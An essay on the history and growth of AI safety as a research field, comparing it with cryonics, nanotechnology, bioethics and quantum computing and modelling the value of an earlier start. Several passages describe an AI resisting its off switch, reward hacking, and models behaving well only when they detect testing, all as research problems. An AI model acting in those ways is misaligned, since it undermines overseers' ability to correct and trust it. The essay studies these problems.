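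Some of the money for research could have been raised before 2014. The 300 teams that applied to FLI asked for an average of about $333,000 each. The Singularity Institute's entire budget of about $500,000 a year would have paid for one or two projects of that size, so it could not have run such a programme by itself. Thiel's $2.25 million investment in DeepMind would have paid for six or seven. Professors wanted grants in 2008 as much as they did in 2015, and Dietterich's remark that funding agencies neglected safety suggests that even a small fund would have attracted applicants. The fund would have needed a donor who preferred supporting six professors to investing in one start-up, and a convincing reason to think the professors' work would matter.

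Somebody could have asked Russell, who was already in the field. He might well have refused to campaign in 2008, given what he told GiveWell about the case for waiting, but supervising a student would have been a smaller request. His reputation among deep learning researchers would not have been an obstacle either, since there were hardly any of them in 2008.

The list of problems in ML terms needed the least money and didn't depend on hardware progress, but the early community disagreed with its allies about whether anyone could produce one. In October 2013 Karnofsky met MIRI's leaders to discuss strategy. He brought Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in computer science there. All three visitors urged MIRI to take its concerns to academics, and Karnofsky wanted it to spend more time with people like Steinhardt's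 colleagues, who worked on AI. Muehlhauser was puzzled because he thought he was already engaging academics, but he and the visitors meant different people, since MIRI was looking mainly for mathematicians.

A year after AlexNet, in a conversation whose transcript Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky said that neural networks were still around but had lost. Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky answered that the newer networks were a different sort of thing, with more theory behind them. That was a fair distinction, but it would not have helped him predict where the field was going.

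Amodei and Steinhardt also disagreed with Yudkowsky about how to hand a problem over to outside researchers, according to MIRI's (2014) summary. Amodei and Steinhardt thought a description in plain English was enough, because academics know how to formalise a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky called it a miracle when somebody could do that, and thought MIRI had to get a problem 50% or even 80% solved before anyone outside could take it on.

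Yudkowsky and Steinhardt then tried it out. Yudkowsky proposed the problem of designing an AI that doesn't try to stop people from pressing its off switch. Steinhardt suggested treating the AI as a program that must halt whenever a certain input changes to 1. Yudkowsky objected that this dodged the difficulty. An AI that wants to build the tallest possible stack of blocks will build a shorter one if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to block the button, and a rule about inputs doesn't remove that reason. Steinhardt eventually saw what he meant, but thought researchers would have to solve several other problems first. The fact that two clever and well-disposed people needed a long discussion to agree on what the question was supports Yudkowsky's view. But they did agree on it, in English, in one afternoon. Fifteen months later, the document attached to the open letter listed the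 off switch among its research problems.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mostly settled the argument in the visitors' favour. Amodei and Steinhardt, writing with four others, described the five problems largely in words and left most of the formalising to the reader. ML researchers took up the work. Yudkowsky's method may have produced deeper problems, but too slowly and for too few people.

This doesn't mean that the same paper could have been written in 2008. At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky brought up the smiley-face example he had once used against Hibbard, and Amodei and Steinhardt told him that this kind of failure seemed implausible. Less than three years later, they helped make reward hacking, a milder version of the same idea, one of the paper's five problems. If two sympathetic researchers with the right training still had doubts a year after AlexNet, the community would have had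 trouble finding anyone to write such a paper five years earlier, unless it had trained that person itself.

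## How other young fields grew or failed to grow

Other fields have grown long before their technology worked, which weakens the claim by defenders of the early AI risk community that AI safety had to wait for deep learning. Snodin and Kinniment, in *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, judge that research on fusion reactors could support itself by 1955, when several governments admitted to having programmes. Decades later there was still no fusion power station. AI got going in 1956 at a workshop at Dartmouth College, where many of the researchers first met, although their programs could do very little.

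Governments wanted fusion and AI, though, and paid for the research. Nobody powerful was asking for AI safety in 2008, and its supporters had to interest researchers who were busy with other work. AI safety is better compared to fields that started at the edge of an established science and needed its help.

### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

After leaving the Singularity Institute, Muehlhauser (2017) studied other young fields in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*. He chose cases partly because they resembled AI risk research as his new employer, Open Philanthropy, saw it in 2016.

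Two of his fields hardly grew. Cryonicists freeze the dead in the hope that future doctors can revive them, and in about fifty years they had frozen only about 250 people. Molecular nanotechnologists want to build machines small enough to assemble products molecule by molecule, and they have never attracted much funding.

Muehlhauser found that both groups made the same mistakes. They courted the public before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of the scientists whose help they most needed, cryobiologists in one case and chemists in the other. Those scientists resented the attention the newcomers were getting, and some wrongly suspected that it had brought in a lot of money. The scientists then shut the newcomers out.

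The Singularity Institute clearly resembled both fields. It ran a public conference before it had published much technical work, and Yudkowsky was rude about AI researchers. But Muehlhauser was very unsure that such behavior had held back cryonics or molecular nanotechnology. Reviving the frozen dead and building with molecular machines may simply be too hard, in which case being more polite would not have helped.

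Darwin (1991) is a cryonicist who admits to being one of the "generals" in the fight with cryobiologists, so he is hardly neutral, but his *Cold War* describes relations as fairly friendly at first. In 1968 the cryobiologist Arthur Rowe gave a cryonics group practical advice by telephone on freezing its first patient. He later became one of the movement's sternest critics and often compared revival to turning hamburger back into a cow. Five cryobiologists sat on the movement's scientific advisory council in March 1969, but by early 1970 colleagues had pressed all five to resign.

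One of the five, Armand Karow, had accepted cryonicists' money for research on freezing rat hearts. He believed he lost a place on the editorial board of the field's journal because of the connection, and he told Darwin he had learned his lesson. In 1982 the Society for Cryobiology gave itself the power to expel anyone who promoted freezing the dead in order to revive them. It kept that rule until December 2017.

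These scientists were willing to help until it began to hurt their standing with colleagues. A sympathetic machine learning professor in 2008 could have faced the same problem if newspapers had been running a lot of stories about killer robots.

Scientists don't always react this way to a far-fetched goal. Darwin points out that by the early 1970s people with spinal injuries were raising money for research on regrowing the spinal cord, which most doctors considered impossible, and that researchers gladly took it. He uses the comparison to make the cryobiologists look unreasonable, but the patients were paying for experiments that scientists could publish, while cryonicists were already freezing people. The Singularity Institute wasn't offering a dubious treatment, so it could have raised money for publishable research as the patients did.

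In nanotechnology, Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley fell out over Drexler's idea of "assemblers", machines that could build almost anything by putting molecules exactly where they were needed. Drexler described them in his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he also warned that machines able to copy themselves might threaten life on Earth. Smalley, who later won a Nobel Prize, read the book in 1991 and said that it had started his own work in nanotechnology. But he came to think that assemblers were impossible, and he feared that nanotechnology would lose its public support because of talk of danger.

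*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced a series of letters in which the two men argued. Smalley had said that an assembler's fingers would be too fat and too sticky to place atoms one by one. Drexler answered that his machines had no such fingers and moved whole reactive molecules into position. Smalley replied that they would then need something like an enzyme to control the reaction, and that enzymes work only in water, where nobody can make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler denied needing enzymes, and Smalley told him he was living in a "pretend world".

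The New Atlantis defended Drexler, arguing that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him, but its support made little difference. According to Muehlhauser, the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative largely left Drexler out and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

Drexler doesn't quite fit Muehlhauser's pattern, because he published a technical paper five years before his popular book, and afterwards earned a doctorate and published a long technical book in 1992. Some scientists still considered him part of the lunatic fringe. So good technical papers might not have protected the early AI risk community from the effects of a famous and frightening book. Smalley also took up only the exciting half of Drexler's message, much as some investors later did with AI.

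### Bioethics, law and free-market economics

Bioethics had an easier start because most doctors didn't want the subject. American doctors had long been the authorities on medical ethics. From the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals over experiments on patients raised hard questions, but most doctors treated them as a distraction from practising medicine. Theologians and philosophers took up the questions instead. Foundations paid for research centres, workshops, fellowships and courses. One centre, the Kennedy Institute at Georgetown University, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years.

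Bioethicists were ready when courts and government commissions needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84% of medical schools required one by 1984.

Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10 million to $20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He thinks they did the obvious things and got lucky. His impression is that the field would have grown much more slowly without them, but he says this is hard to know and that his whole account could be substantially wrong. He also quotes the historian Robert Baker, who notes that in Europe medical societies kept control of medical ethics and bioethicists remained second-tier authorities. This comparison supports the idea that a new field grows more easily when no established group controls its subject.

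Few people worked on AI risk in 2008, as had once been true of bioethics, and $10 million would have funded the Singularity Institute for about twenty years. But bioethicists didn't need doctors to do the research. They wrote about operations that surgeons were already performing, and judges and officials listened to them whether doctors liked it or not. The same approach in 2008 might have produced an academic field of AI ethics or policy a few years sooner, but it would not have persuaded anyone in ML to work on reward hacking.

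Law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal questions, is closer to what the critics have in mind because its promoters set out to train insiders. Henry Manne, a legal scholar, ran several-week economics courses for law professors and similar ones for judges. He also raised money for economics students to take law degrees, and 16 of the 33 who did so got academic jobs. The field also benefited from having easy early problems. One professor recalled getting tenure for pointing out that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. Reward hacking may have offered similarly easy problems in 2008.

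In Muehlhauser's history of free-market economics, 26 thinkers met in 1938 to discuss how to revive economic liberalism. They and their successors developed their ideas for decades while most governments adopted opposing policies, and they had a programme ready when high inflation and unemployment discredited those policies in the 1970s. Safety researchers who had spent the 2000s preparing could have used AlexNet in the same way. However, Muehlhauser thinks the economists may have succeeded mainly because their policies suited rich people and large companies, who could afford to promote them. AI safety lacked this advantage in 2008, since no industry stood to profit from it.

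### Ten fields and 29 factors

People can nearly always tell a convincing story about why a field grew. Snodin, then at FHI, explains that he and Megan Kinniment tried to guard against this by recording the same facts about every field they looked at. Kinniment's *Self-sustaining fields literature review* (2021) surveyed earlier research for the project, but she and Snodin found no study with quite the same aim.

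They chose ten fields that each aimed to develop a technology: AI, fusion power, quantum computing, RNA vaccines, solid-state batteries, genetic circuits, DNA nanotechnology, lab-grown meat, a programme to reverse ageing, and atomically precise manufacturing, which is close to what Drexler proposed. For each year, mostly from 1920 to 2020, they recorded whether each of 29 factors was present. The factors included an early prototype, a prestigious advocate, and at least $1 million a year, in 1990 dollars, from funders who accepted that the work might fail. They also judged when somebody first deliberately explored the technology and when, if ever, the field became self-sustaining.

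Eight fields succeeded, after 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years, a median of 18. The ageing programme and atomically precise manufacturing had not succeeded, one after 31 years and the other after 40.

Fields with fewer than 13 factors were unlikely to become self-sustaining in the following year, while those with more than 20 had a good chance. In the two decades before it became self-sustaining, a field typically gained risk-tolerant funding, a few researchers who kept in touch, practical designs, an early prototype and often a well-known paper. Several fields became self-sustaining without a prestigious advocate or much public awareness, which is some evidence against the view that AI safety mainly lacked a famous professor.

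All eight successful fields had a prototype by the year they became self-sustaining, and none of them faced pushback from mainstream scientists at that point. The two fields that failed had no prototype and did face pushback. Both had received risk-tolerant funding for a decade or more, so money was evidently not enough to make a field succeed.

Even a very crude prototype counted, such as an early fusion reactor that produced far too few reactions to generate power. By that standard, AI safety arguably had prototypes before 2014, such as the 2009 program that learned from human approval and the 2012 method for exploring without getting stuck. Dedicated funding was scarcer. FHI and MIRI together spent $1.75 million in 2014, slightly less than $1 million in 1990 dollars, so the field only reached Snodin and Kinniment's funding threshold at about the time it took off.

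Ten hand-picked fields can't prove much, as Snodin stresses. He and Kinniment preferred large fields, partly because information about them was easier to find, and this excluded most fields that failed early. The two failures they included were ideas popular among futurists and people around LessWrong, who like ambitious projects that mainstream scientists tend to dislike. Snodin and Kinniment would probably not have noticed a dull field that failed for lack of money.

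Chance could also explain a good deal. If pushback had nothing to do with success and two of the ten fields happened to face it, there would still be a 1 in 45 chance that they were the two that failed. If each of the 29 factors independently separated two random fields from the other eight, the chance that at least one factor matched the two failures would be 48%, and the chance that two or more did would be about 14%.

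The data depend heavily on judgement too. The person who recorded a field's factors also decided when the field had become self-sustaining, usually after 10 to 20 hours of research, and may have favoured a year in which several factors changed. Some factors, such as a network of researchers, are almost part of the definition of a self-sustaining field. Snodin also noticed that pushback was slightly more likely to appear as other factors increased. The correlation is too small to rely on, but it makes sense that scientists would start objecting to a field only once it was prominent enough to annoy them.

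The time each field took to become self-sustaining is more informative, although it depends on the same judgements. Only one of the ten did so in less than 16 years.

### DNA nanotechnology

DNA nanotechnologists build tiny shapes and machines out of DNA, using the rule that its four chemical letters stick together only in certain pairs. In *The Crystallographic Roots of DNA Nanotechnology* (2014), Ned Seeman recalls having the idea in a campus pub in September 1980. He was in the fourth year of a five-year post in a biology department in Albany, New York, and considered it an extremely dangerous time to change direction.

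Snodin and Kinniment describe him as a lone champion who "plugged away for 20 years", until the tools for making and examining DNA structures were good enough to produce exciting results, which attracted other groups. They judge that the field became self-sustaining in 2001. Gerhard's *Coming Into the Fold* credits Paul Rothemund with transforming it in 2006 by introducing a new way to make shapes and patterns.

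Seeman's own account is more about people. He recruited no graduate students in his first seven years at Albany, where few students cared for the chemistry and physics he needed. In 1988 he moved to the chemistry department at New York University, where his interests were close to the mainstream, and students soon joined him. The first built a cube-like structure out of DNA in 1990. In 1995 he went to the first meeting on computing with DNA and met Rothemund, among others. Many of the people who later moved into DNA nanotechnology came from the DNA computing community.

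The field lost much of its first eight years because its champion was in the wrong department to attract students, a problem better tools would not have solved. The early AI risk community had a worse version of this problem, since most of its members were not in a computer science department.

### Quantum computing

Interest in quantum computing surged before the hardware existed. A quantum computer would use the physics of atoms and other very small things to do some calculations far faster than ordinary computers can. The physicist Richard Feynman proposed the idea in 1981, and for thirteen years it interested only a small number of theorists. Preskill (2021) writes in *Quantum computing 40 years later* that interest skyrocketed when Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, found a fast way for such a machine to factor large numbers.

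Shor's method works because factoring can be turned into a search for a repeating pattern. For example, if you start from 1, keep doubling, and divide each result by 15, the remainders are 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, repeating every four steps. So 2⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15, and since 2⁴ − 1 = (2² − 1)(2² + 1) = 3 × 5, the factors are 3 and 5. When a number has hundreds of digits, the pattern can be far too long for an ordinary computer to find this way, but a quantum computer could find it quickly. Much of the world's encryption relied on nobody being able to factor such numbers.

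In *The Early Days of Quantum Computation*, Shor (2022) recalls giving a talk in April 1994 on a problem related to factoring. By the weekend, a colleague had heard a rumour that he could factor numbers and phoned to ask about it. The talk had not included a factoring algorithm, but Shor had found one by the time of the call. By the end of August, researchers had presented the result at conferences at Cornell and in Santa Fe and Boulder, and a US government agency had arranged another conference because of it. *A Re-evaluation of Shor's Algorithm* quotes researchers who had just written that an efficient factoring algorithm would be a good way of "pumping funding" into quantum computers. Shor found one within hours after they sent off the paper.

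Some very good physicists doubted that anyone could build a quantum computer. In a calculation of a billion steps, each step would have to be accurate to about one part in a billion. Engineers usually protect data from unreliable parts by keeping spare copies, but an unknown quantum state can't be copied. Shor found a way around this by spreading the information in one quantum bit across nine. By the end of 1996, theorists had proved that a quantum computer could run for as long as necessary, provided that errors were rare enough and not too strongly correlated. Snodin and Kinniment say the field became self-sustaining that year, when the US government announced its interest. Experimenters had only recently built the first quantum logic gate.

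This counts against the idea that a field can't grow until its systems work. But Shor built on work from the quiet years before 1994. He took up the subject after Umesh Vazirani, a computer scientist, gave a talk about it at Bell Labs in 1992. He got the key idea from a paper by Daniel Simon, which he read as a committee member for a leading conference. The committee rejected the paper although Shor argued for it, and another conference published it later that year. Vazirani's talk is a good model for outreach to machine learning researchers because a specialist explained a specific problem to talented people outside the subject, without having to alarm them or win them over to a cause.

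### What these histories would predict for AI safety

If AI safety had followed the path of DNA nanotechnology from 2000, a professor would have worked on it with a few students for most of two decades, and the field would have become self-sustaining around 2020. By then, deep learning had already made the actual field much larger than that. It's also hard to say who the professor would have been, since Yudkowsky was still trying to build powerful AI and Russell and Ng weren't trying to start a safety field.

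A champion of AI safety who began in 2008 would have been luckier than Seeman, because the tools were only four years away and an ML group would have been the right place to wait for them. But judging by how long the other fields took to become self-sustaining, AI safety was very unlikely to get there by 2012.

The history of quantum computing supports the Singularity Institute's approach more than its critics' view. The institute focused on theory, and a single striking theorem might have transformed its prospects in 2000 or 2008. But other experts could check Shor's result within days, and it threatened encryption, which governments already cared about. Nobody in the early AI risk community produced a theorem about controlling AI that had a comparable effect, and they couldn't have planned to produce one in a particular year. The best way to improve the odds would have been to give talented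 outsiders a clear problem, as Vazirani did.

In late 2012 AlexNet was both a better tool and a surprising result. Based on either history, one would expect rapid growth after that, even without much help from the early community.

The histories of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology suggest that outreach could have left AI safety worse off. Suppose the Singularity Institute had run a successful media campaign in 2008. AI researchers would have seen outsiders with few technical results getting more attention than they did while predicting that AI research would kill everyone. Some would have responded publicly, and friendly researchers such as Russell would have had to decide whether associating with the institute was worth the trouble.

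Loud outreach in 2014 annoyed many AI researchers but did not lead them to shut anyone out. By then, however, there were working systems and a respected insider to speak up. A campaign in 2008 would have caused the same annoyance without these advantages, so it would probably have done more harm than good. The institute already had some of the habits that Muehlhauser found in cryonics, and it may have avoided a similar outcome only because few ML researchers had heard of it.

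Machine learning had no single society that could expel people, as cryobiology did, so a backlash would have been less formal. Reviewers would have been quicker to reject papers that mentioned AI safety, and supervisors would have steered students away from it. Krueger might have arrived in Montreal in 2013 to find that his professors had already denounced the subject in public. It would then have been much harder for Bengio to change his mind over a few dozen emails.

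## How much an earlier start would have been worth

A head start would have given AI safety some early research and researchers. As the critics point out, the researchers would have stayed useful longer than the research, so the value of the lost years depends largely on whether early recruits would have attracted others to the field.

### Ord on early and late work

The FHI philosopher Toby Ord wrote *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* in July 2014, just before the field began to grow quickly. His main reason for delaying work on existential risks, which are risks that could permanently ruin humanity's future, is that it's hard to see far in advance what work will be useful. Someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe may find that AI was not the biggest danger, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have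 solved it anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Later researchers will also have better tools. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

Other kinds of work are worth more if people do them early. People in a movement heading in the wrong direction should find out as soon as possible, and a person who needs a degree should get it at the start of a career. Recruitment benefits most from an early start, because recruits can bring in more recruits. Ord guessed that one early hour of movement building could produce a hundred hours of work later. Recruits, money and influence also keep their value if the original plan turns out to be wrong, because they can be put to other uses.

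He was less sure about serial depth, the idea that some research has to happen in order, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. That would be a reason to begin early even with few people. But the examples he knew from business suggested a lead of only a couple of years.

Ord's essay supports the critics on recruitment and the defenders on research, but the two are hard to separate. Ord conceded that a subject may need some early research to earn the academic credibility that attracts mainstream researchers, and that a movement would struggle to survive if its ideas stayed abstract for too long. An ML professor in 2008 would have needed something to work on. A paper from that year could have been worth writing if it drew in two students, even if it has no technical value today.

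In a note added later, Ord credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with another reason to start research early. If the danger arrives sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it, so each of them will have mattered more. In 2014 Ord was relying on a survey in which experts gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, and the most prominent AI researchers gave even odds by 2050. Those dates seemed to leave plenty of time to recruit first and do the research afterwards.

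In *Broad Timelines*, Ord put his median date for AI that transforms the world, as of March 2026, at 2038, with an 80% range from three to a hundred years away. He now gives more weight to how neglected AI safety is, which makes direct work more valuable before many others join the field. He also lists projects that take years to produce results, including founding a research field, finishing a doctorate and training students. The critics wish the early community had done these things in 2008.

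### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a field starts with N₀ researchers and grows at a continuous rate g, so that it has N₀e^(gt) researchers after t years. Over T years, they put in a total of

N₀/g · (e^(gT) − 1)

researcher-years, where a researcher-year is one person working full time for a year.

This illustration assumes that five researchers start at the beginning of 2014 and that the field grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year. Growth over a full year is then 28%, because newcomers start attracting others straight away, and the field doubles about every 2.8 years. By the start of 2026, everyone in the field has together put in 5/0.25 × (e³ − 1) ≈ 382 researcher-years.

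If the same growth had begun in 2008, the total would be about 1,780. The difference is so large because starting six years earlier, with only a few researchers, adds six years of growth at the end, when there are several hundred. But this assumes AI safety could have grown by 25% a year before AlexNet. The slow growth of other young fields makes that unlikely, and the early community would also have needed money for the new people.

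In a more cautious version, five extra people join in 2008 but attract nobody until 2014. They put in 30 researcher-years by then, and the field starts growing from ten people instead of five. The total is 30 + 2 × 381.7 ≈ 793, a gain of about 410, of which only 30 come from work done before 2014. If only a tenth of that early work stayed useful, the total would fall to 766. So the critics are right that what the early recruits worked on would hardly matter, provided they went on to attract others.

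That condition matters far more than the quality of the early research. If the five recruits never attracted anyone else, they would add only their own 90 researcher-years between 2008 and 2026. In an intermediate case, two of them would become professors in 2016 and each would bring one new researcher into the field every year. Those newcomers would add 100 researcher-years by 2026, for a total gain of 190.

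The calculation assumes that powerful AI arrives in 2026 and counts no safety work after that. If outreach had brought that date forward, the field would have lost the work of its final years, when it had the most people. The table shows how large a speed-up would cancel the gain from each kind of head start.

| What happens | Researcher-years by 2026 | Speed-up that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
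| Five researchers start in 2014 | 382 | no gain to cancel |
| The same growth starts in 2008 | 1,780 | 6 years |
| Five extra people join in 2008, but growth waits until 2014 | 793 | 2.9 years |
| Five extra people join in 2008, and two become professors | 572 | 1.8 years |
| Five extra people join in 2008 and attract nobody | 472 | just under 1 year |

Most of the 2.9-year gain comes from starting with ten people instead of five, which puts the field one doubling, or 2.8 years, ahead. The work done before 2014 adds the rest. If only a tenth of that work stayed useful, a speed-up of 2.6 years would be enough to cancel the gain.

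The growth rate makes a much bigger difference:

| Continuous growth per year | Five start in 2014 | Same growth from 2008 | Five extra from 2008, growth from 2014 | Speed-up that cancels the gain from the five extra people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 168 | 463 | 367 | 4.5 years |
| 25% | 382 | 1,780 | 793 | 2.9 years |
| 35% | 938 | 7,765 | 1,907 | 2.0 years |

Fast growth makes early recruits more valuable, but it also makes a speed-up more harmful, because more of the work falls in the last few years. No field can grow this fast forever. Ord expected movements to level off once the most naturally interested people had joined. If AI safety were going to level off at 1,000 researchers anyway, a field that began with ten people would get there 2.8 years before one that began with five, and after that its lead would stop growing.

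### Comparison with the real field

The most recent full count of people working full-time on AI safety, from September 2025, is about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. A similar count in 2022 was about 300 and 100, respectively. Both counts are rough because they rely on public lists of organisations and on guesses about how many of their staff work on safety.

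The 2025 count includes one organisation twice. It lists ten researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley, though someone who works there estimated 18. It lists only 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, while another count puts the company's safety staff at roughly 200. It also omits many academics who work on safety without using the label, so the true total is probably higher.

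The size of the field in its early years is even harder to estimate. A curve fitted to the 2025 data shows technical staff growing by 21% a year since 2010, but the fit uses each organisation's current staff count for every year since it opened. DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, its first year. This makes the early field look too big and its growth too slow. Someone who was around at the time remembers at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI in 2015.

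Thirty people in 2014, growing at a continuous 25% a year, would have become about 600 by 2026, which is close to the real number of technical researchers. Five people would have become only about 100. So the growth rate in the example is reasonable, but the starting number is too low, at least if it is meant to include everyone who worked on the problem.

If the field starts with 30 people, five extra recruits from 2008 still add about 410 researcher-years. But bringing powerful AI forward by less than eight months would now cancel the gain, because a field of about 600 people would lose that time. Defenders of the early community could fairly prefer this figure to 2.9 years. Critics might reply that hardly any of the 30 could have written an ML paper, so five is a better guess at how many were the kind of researcher they have in mind. That's true, but if powerful AI arrived early, it would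 cut short everyone's work, including the philosophers'.

If the five recruits attracted nobody, a speed-up of under two months would be enough.

It seems very unlikely that five doctoral students writing about safe exploration could have sped up AI by eight months, since thousands of other people were already working on ML. It is more plausible that an introduction like the one that helped DeepMind could have done so.

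A gain of 410 researcher-years also looks smaller beside today's field, whose roughly 600 technical researchers do that much work in eight months. By Cotton-Barratt's reasoning, the early years would still count for more than this comparison suggests, because so few other people were working in the field then. But if the head start consisted only of extra hours, today's field could make it up fairly quickly.

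### Whether companies would have done the work anyway

Some AI safety research is also commercially useful. A company can't easily sell a chatbot that ignores its instructions, and customers with a lot at stake would like to know why a system made a decision. Researchers had a similar practical motive to study safe exploration. If companies would have done half of the extra work anyway, the gain of 410 falls to about 205, or to about 100 if they would have done three quarters of it.

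Companies have spent surprisingly little on safety, given this incentive. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. She described the investment in safety roles as tiny compared with the money going into more powerful systems. The comparison depends on who counts as safety staff, since some engineers who make a product reliable won't have "safety" in their job titles. Still, a few hundred people is not many for an industry of this size.

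Companies have the most reason to fix faults that their customers notice, and less reason to study a failure that has not happened yet, such as a model that behaves well in tests because it can tell it is being tested. Early recruits would have made the most difference by working on failures of this second kind. Where companies would eventually have dealt with a problem themselves, an earlier solution helps only if somebody uses it in the meantime.

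The same objection applies to people, and it weakens the critics' case more there. Some researchers outreach could have won over in 2008 would have joined in 2014 or 2015 anyway, once *Superintelligence* and the first grants appeared. If all five extra recruits in the example were like that, recruiting them early would have gained 30 researcher-years instead of 410. Each would also have had six more years of experience, and how much that is worth depends on what experienced people do for a field.

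### What early recruits went on to do

Evans and Krueger both entered AI early, largely out of worry about extinction, and now lead research groups. In the 2025 count, Krueger's group has 15 people and Truthful AI, which Evans founded, has three. If two people who joined in 2013 had attracted others at a continuous growth rate of 25% a year, there would have been about 40 of them by 2025. The two groups' total of 18 is less than half of that, though it leaves out former students and colleagues who have moved on.

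Steinhardt was still a doctoral student when he argued with Yudkowsky about the off switch in 2013. His research group has nine people, according to the count. Christiano, who warned Kruel about his clumsy questions in 2011, founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021. One of its projects became METR, an organisation with about 31 staff that tests what AI models can do.

Some people who arrived a little later advanced even faster. In 2015 Chris Olah was working at Google, Amanda Askell was writing a doctorate in philosophy, and Buck Shlegeris was a software engineer at PayPal. Olah established mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Shlegeris co-founded Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, the same year. Askell now leads the work on the character of Anthropic's model Claude. None of them could have had quite the same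 career starting in 2008, because there were no large neural networks to study and no language models whose character needed shaping.

AI governance is a similar example. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found the field and Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their advice.

These careers are the best evidence for the critics' claim that talent compounds. But they are all careers of people who did well, and anyone who joined early, lost interest and left would be hard to find now. Of the people who took part in MATS before 2025, about 80% went on to work in AI safety and 10% founded an organisation. At that rate, a group of five recruits would have a 41% chance of including at least one founder. MATS selects its participants from a huge number of applicants and gives them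 mentors, so a recruit in 2008 would probably have had worse odds.

Successful outreach also has downsides. Olah and Askell work at a company that builds some of the world's most powerful models, so their careers should be counted among both the benefits and the downsides.

It also takes a long time to become senior. Krueger took most of a decade to go from a master's degree to leading a group. A student who started in 2008 would probably not have supervised anyone until about 2016, so the version of the calculation with two professors seems more realistic to me than the one in which all five recruits multiply at 25% a year from 2014. An established professor could have supervised students much sooner, so the failure to approach Russell seems to have mattered more than the failure to recruit any particular student.

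The field now lacks experienced people. Training programmes expect to turn out 2,000 to 2,500 junior researchers in 2026, and organisations struggle to find enough senior researchers to supervise them. Five people who had finished doctorates in 2013 would be among the most experienced in the field. If each could supervise four newcomers at a time, together they could take on 20, or about 1% of this year's graduates. In 2016, when the whole field was a few dozen people, being able to supervise 20 newcomers would have made a very large difference.
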